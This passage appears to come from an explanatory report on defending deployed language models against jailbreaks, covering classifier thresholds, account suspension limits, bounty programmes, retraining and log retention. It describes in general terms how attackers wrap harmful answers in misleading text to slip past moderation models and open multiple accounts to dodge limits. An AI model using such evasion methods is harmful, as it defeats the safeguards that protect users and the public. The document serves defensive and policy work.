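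The mistakes also mainly affect people who ask about sensitive subjects, such as chemistry students. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits on both ordinary conversations and harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals. A developer could include harmful answers with misleading text added to them in the examples the system must catch, so that the chosen threshold reflects this risk too.

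### Limiting attempts and reviewing accounts

No single check will stop every attack, so the operator also has to respond to repeated attempts. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) describe several layers of protection, beginning with access controls and limits on what a user can submit. They assume that some attacks will succeed, so they add a layer for monitoring the system and managing incidents.

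In the earlier example, each attempt had a 6 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts was 71 percent. Suspending an account after three failed attempts would reduce this to about 17 percent. But a user who opened ten accounts could make thirty attempts, so the limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

A limit on flags that never resets would eventually catch harmless users. With a false positive rate of 0.38 percent and independent errors, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have about a 73 percent chance of getting at least three flags. Someone who sent 50 in a day would have about a 0.1 percent chance of getting three flags that day. Counting flags by the day is much fairer to harmless users, although it gives a patient attacker more attempts. A chemist's flags would cluster, so their actual risk would be higher.

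Before suspending a user, a reviewer can look for patterns across that user's exchanges. One flagged chemistry question is weak evidence of misuse, but dozens of versions of the same dangerous request, each asking for different text around the answer, are much stronger.

Account suspensions can also hinder legitimate research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial chatbots partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Operators who want outside researchers to test their systems need to give those researchers approved access.

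### Rewards, reports and retraining

A reward programme gives people a reason to report a weakness instead of using it. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the 2025 programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

Anthropic later raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for methods that worked on fewer questions. This makes sense if the main concern is someone who needs help with every step of making a weapon. But a participant may earn little for reporting text that changes the moderation model's verdict on one kind of answer, even though the developer could use the report to fix the model. A separate, smaller reward for finding such text would encourage these reports.

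Ordinary users can also report harmful answers and software faults. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to protect those systems against adversarial attacks and report serious incidents to the authorities, once its rules for such systems apply. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues treat any unintended output that reaches a user as an incident, but under the Act an incident is serious only if it leads to consequences such as death or major property damage.

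When someone reports a new kind of added text, the developer can retrain the model with varied examples of it. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust with more training data and, in general, with a wider range of text transformations. The developer then needs a different kind of added text to test the model on unfamiliar input, because the model has already been trained on this one.

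Retraining can also fix one weakness and create another, so the developer should repeat the whole paired test, including the harmless answers. The developer can then run the new model on live traffic, without letting it block anything, to see how many more answers it would block than the old one. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest keeping an assurance case, a structured record of the claims about a system's safety and the evidence for each. The developer records each new attack as an objection to a claim, and must either answer the objection or withdraw the claim.

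### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Reviewing accounts and investigating reports require stored conversations, which may include medical questions, business plans or private messages. An operator can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by keeping only scores and flag counts for most users, storing the full text of flagged exchanges for a limited time, and restricting who can read them. Even then, most of the people whose conversations reviewers read may have done nothing wrong.

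An operator that keeps only flagged exchanges also deletes the evidence of what its moderation missed, because the system doesn't flag an answer if the added text works. Random checks of unflagged answers would seldom find these misses. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and gets past moderation, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing one.

If the operator stores every conversation for a month, a retrained model can search the old answers for a newly reported kind of text. This would find many more of the missed cases, but it means keeping everyone's conversations to catch a few users. Reward programmes can supply examples less intrusively, because participants know that others will examine their attempts. Anthropic's later programme had explicit terms on how the company would store and use the data. But participants may not try the same methods as users who are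 hiding what they do.
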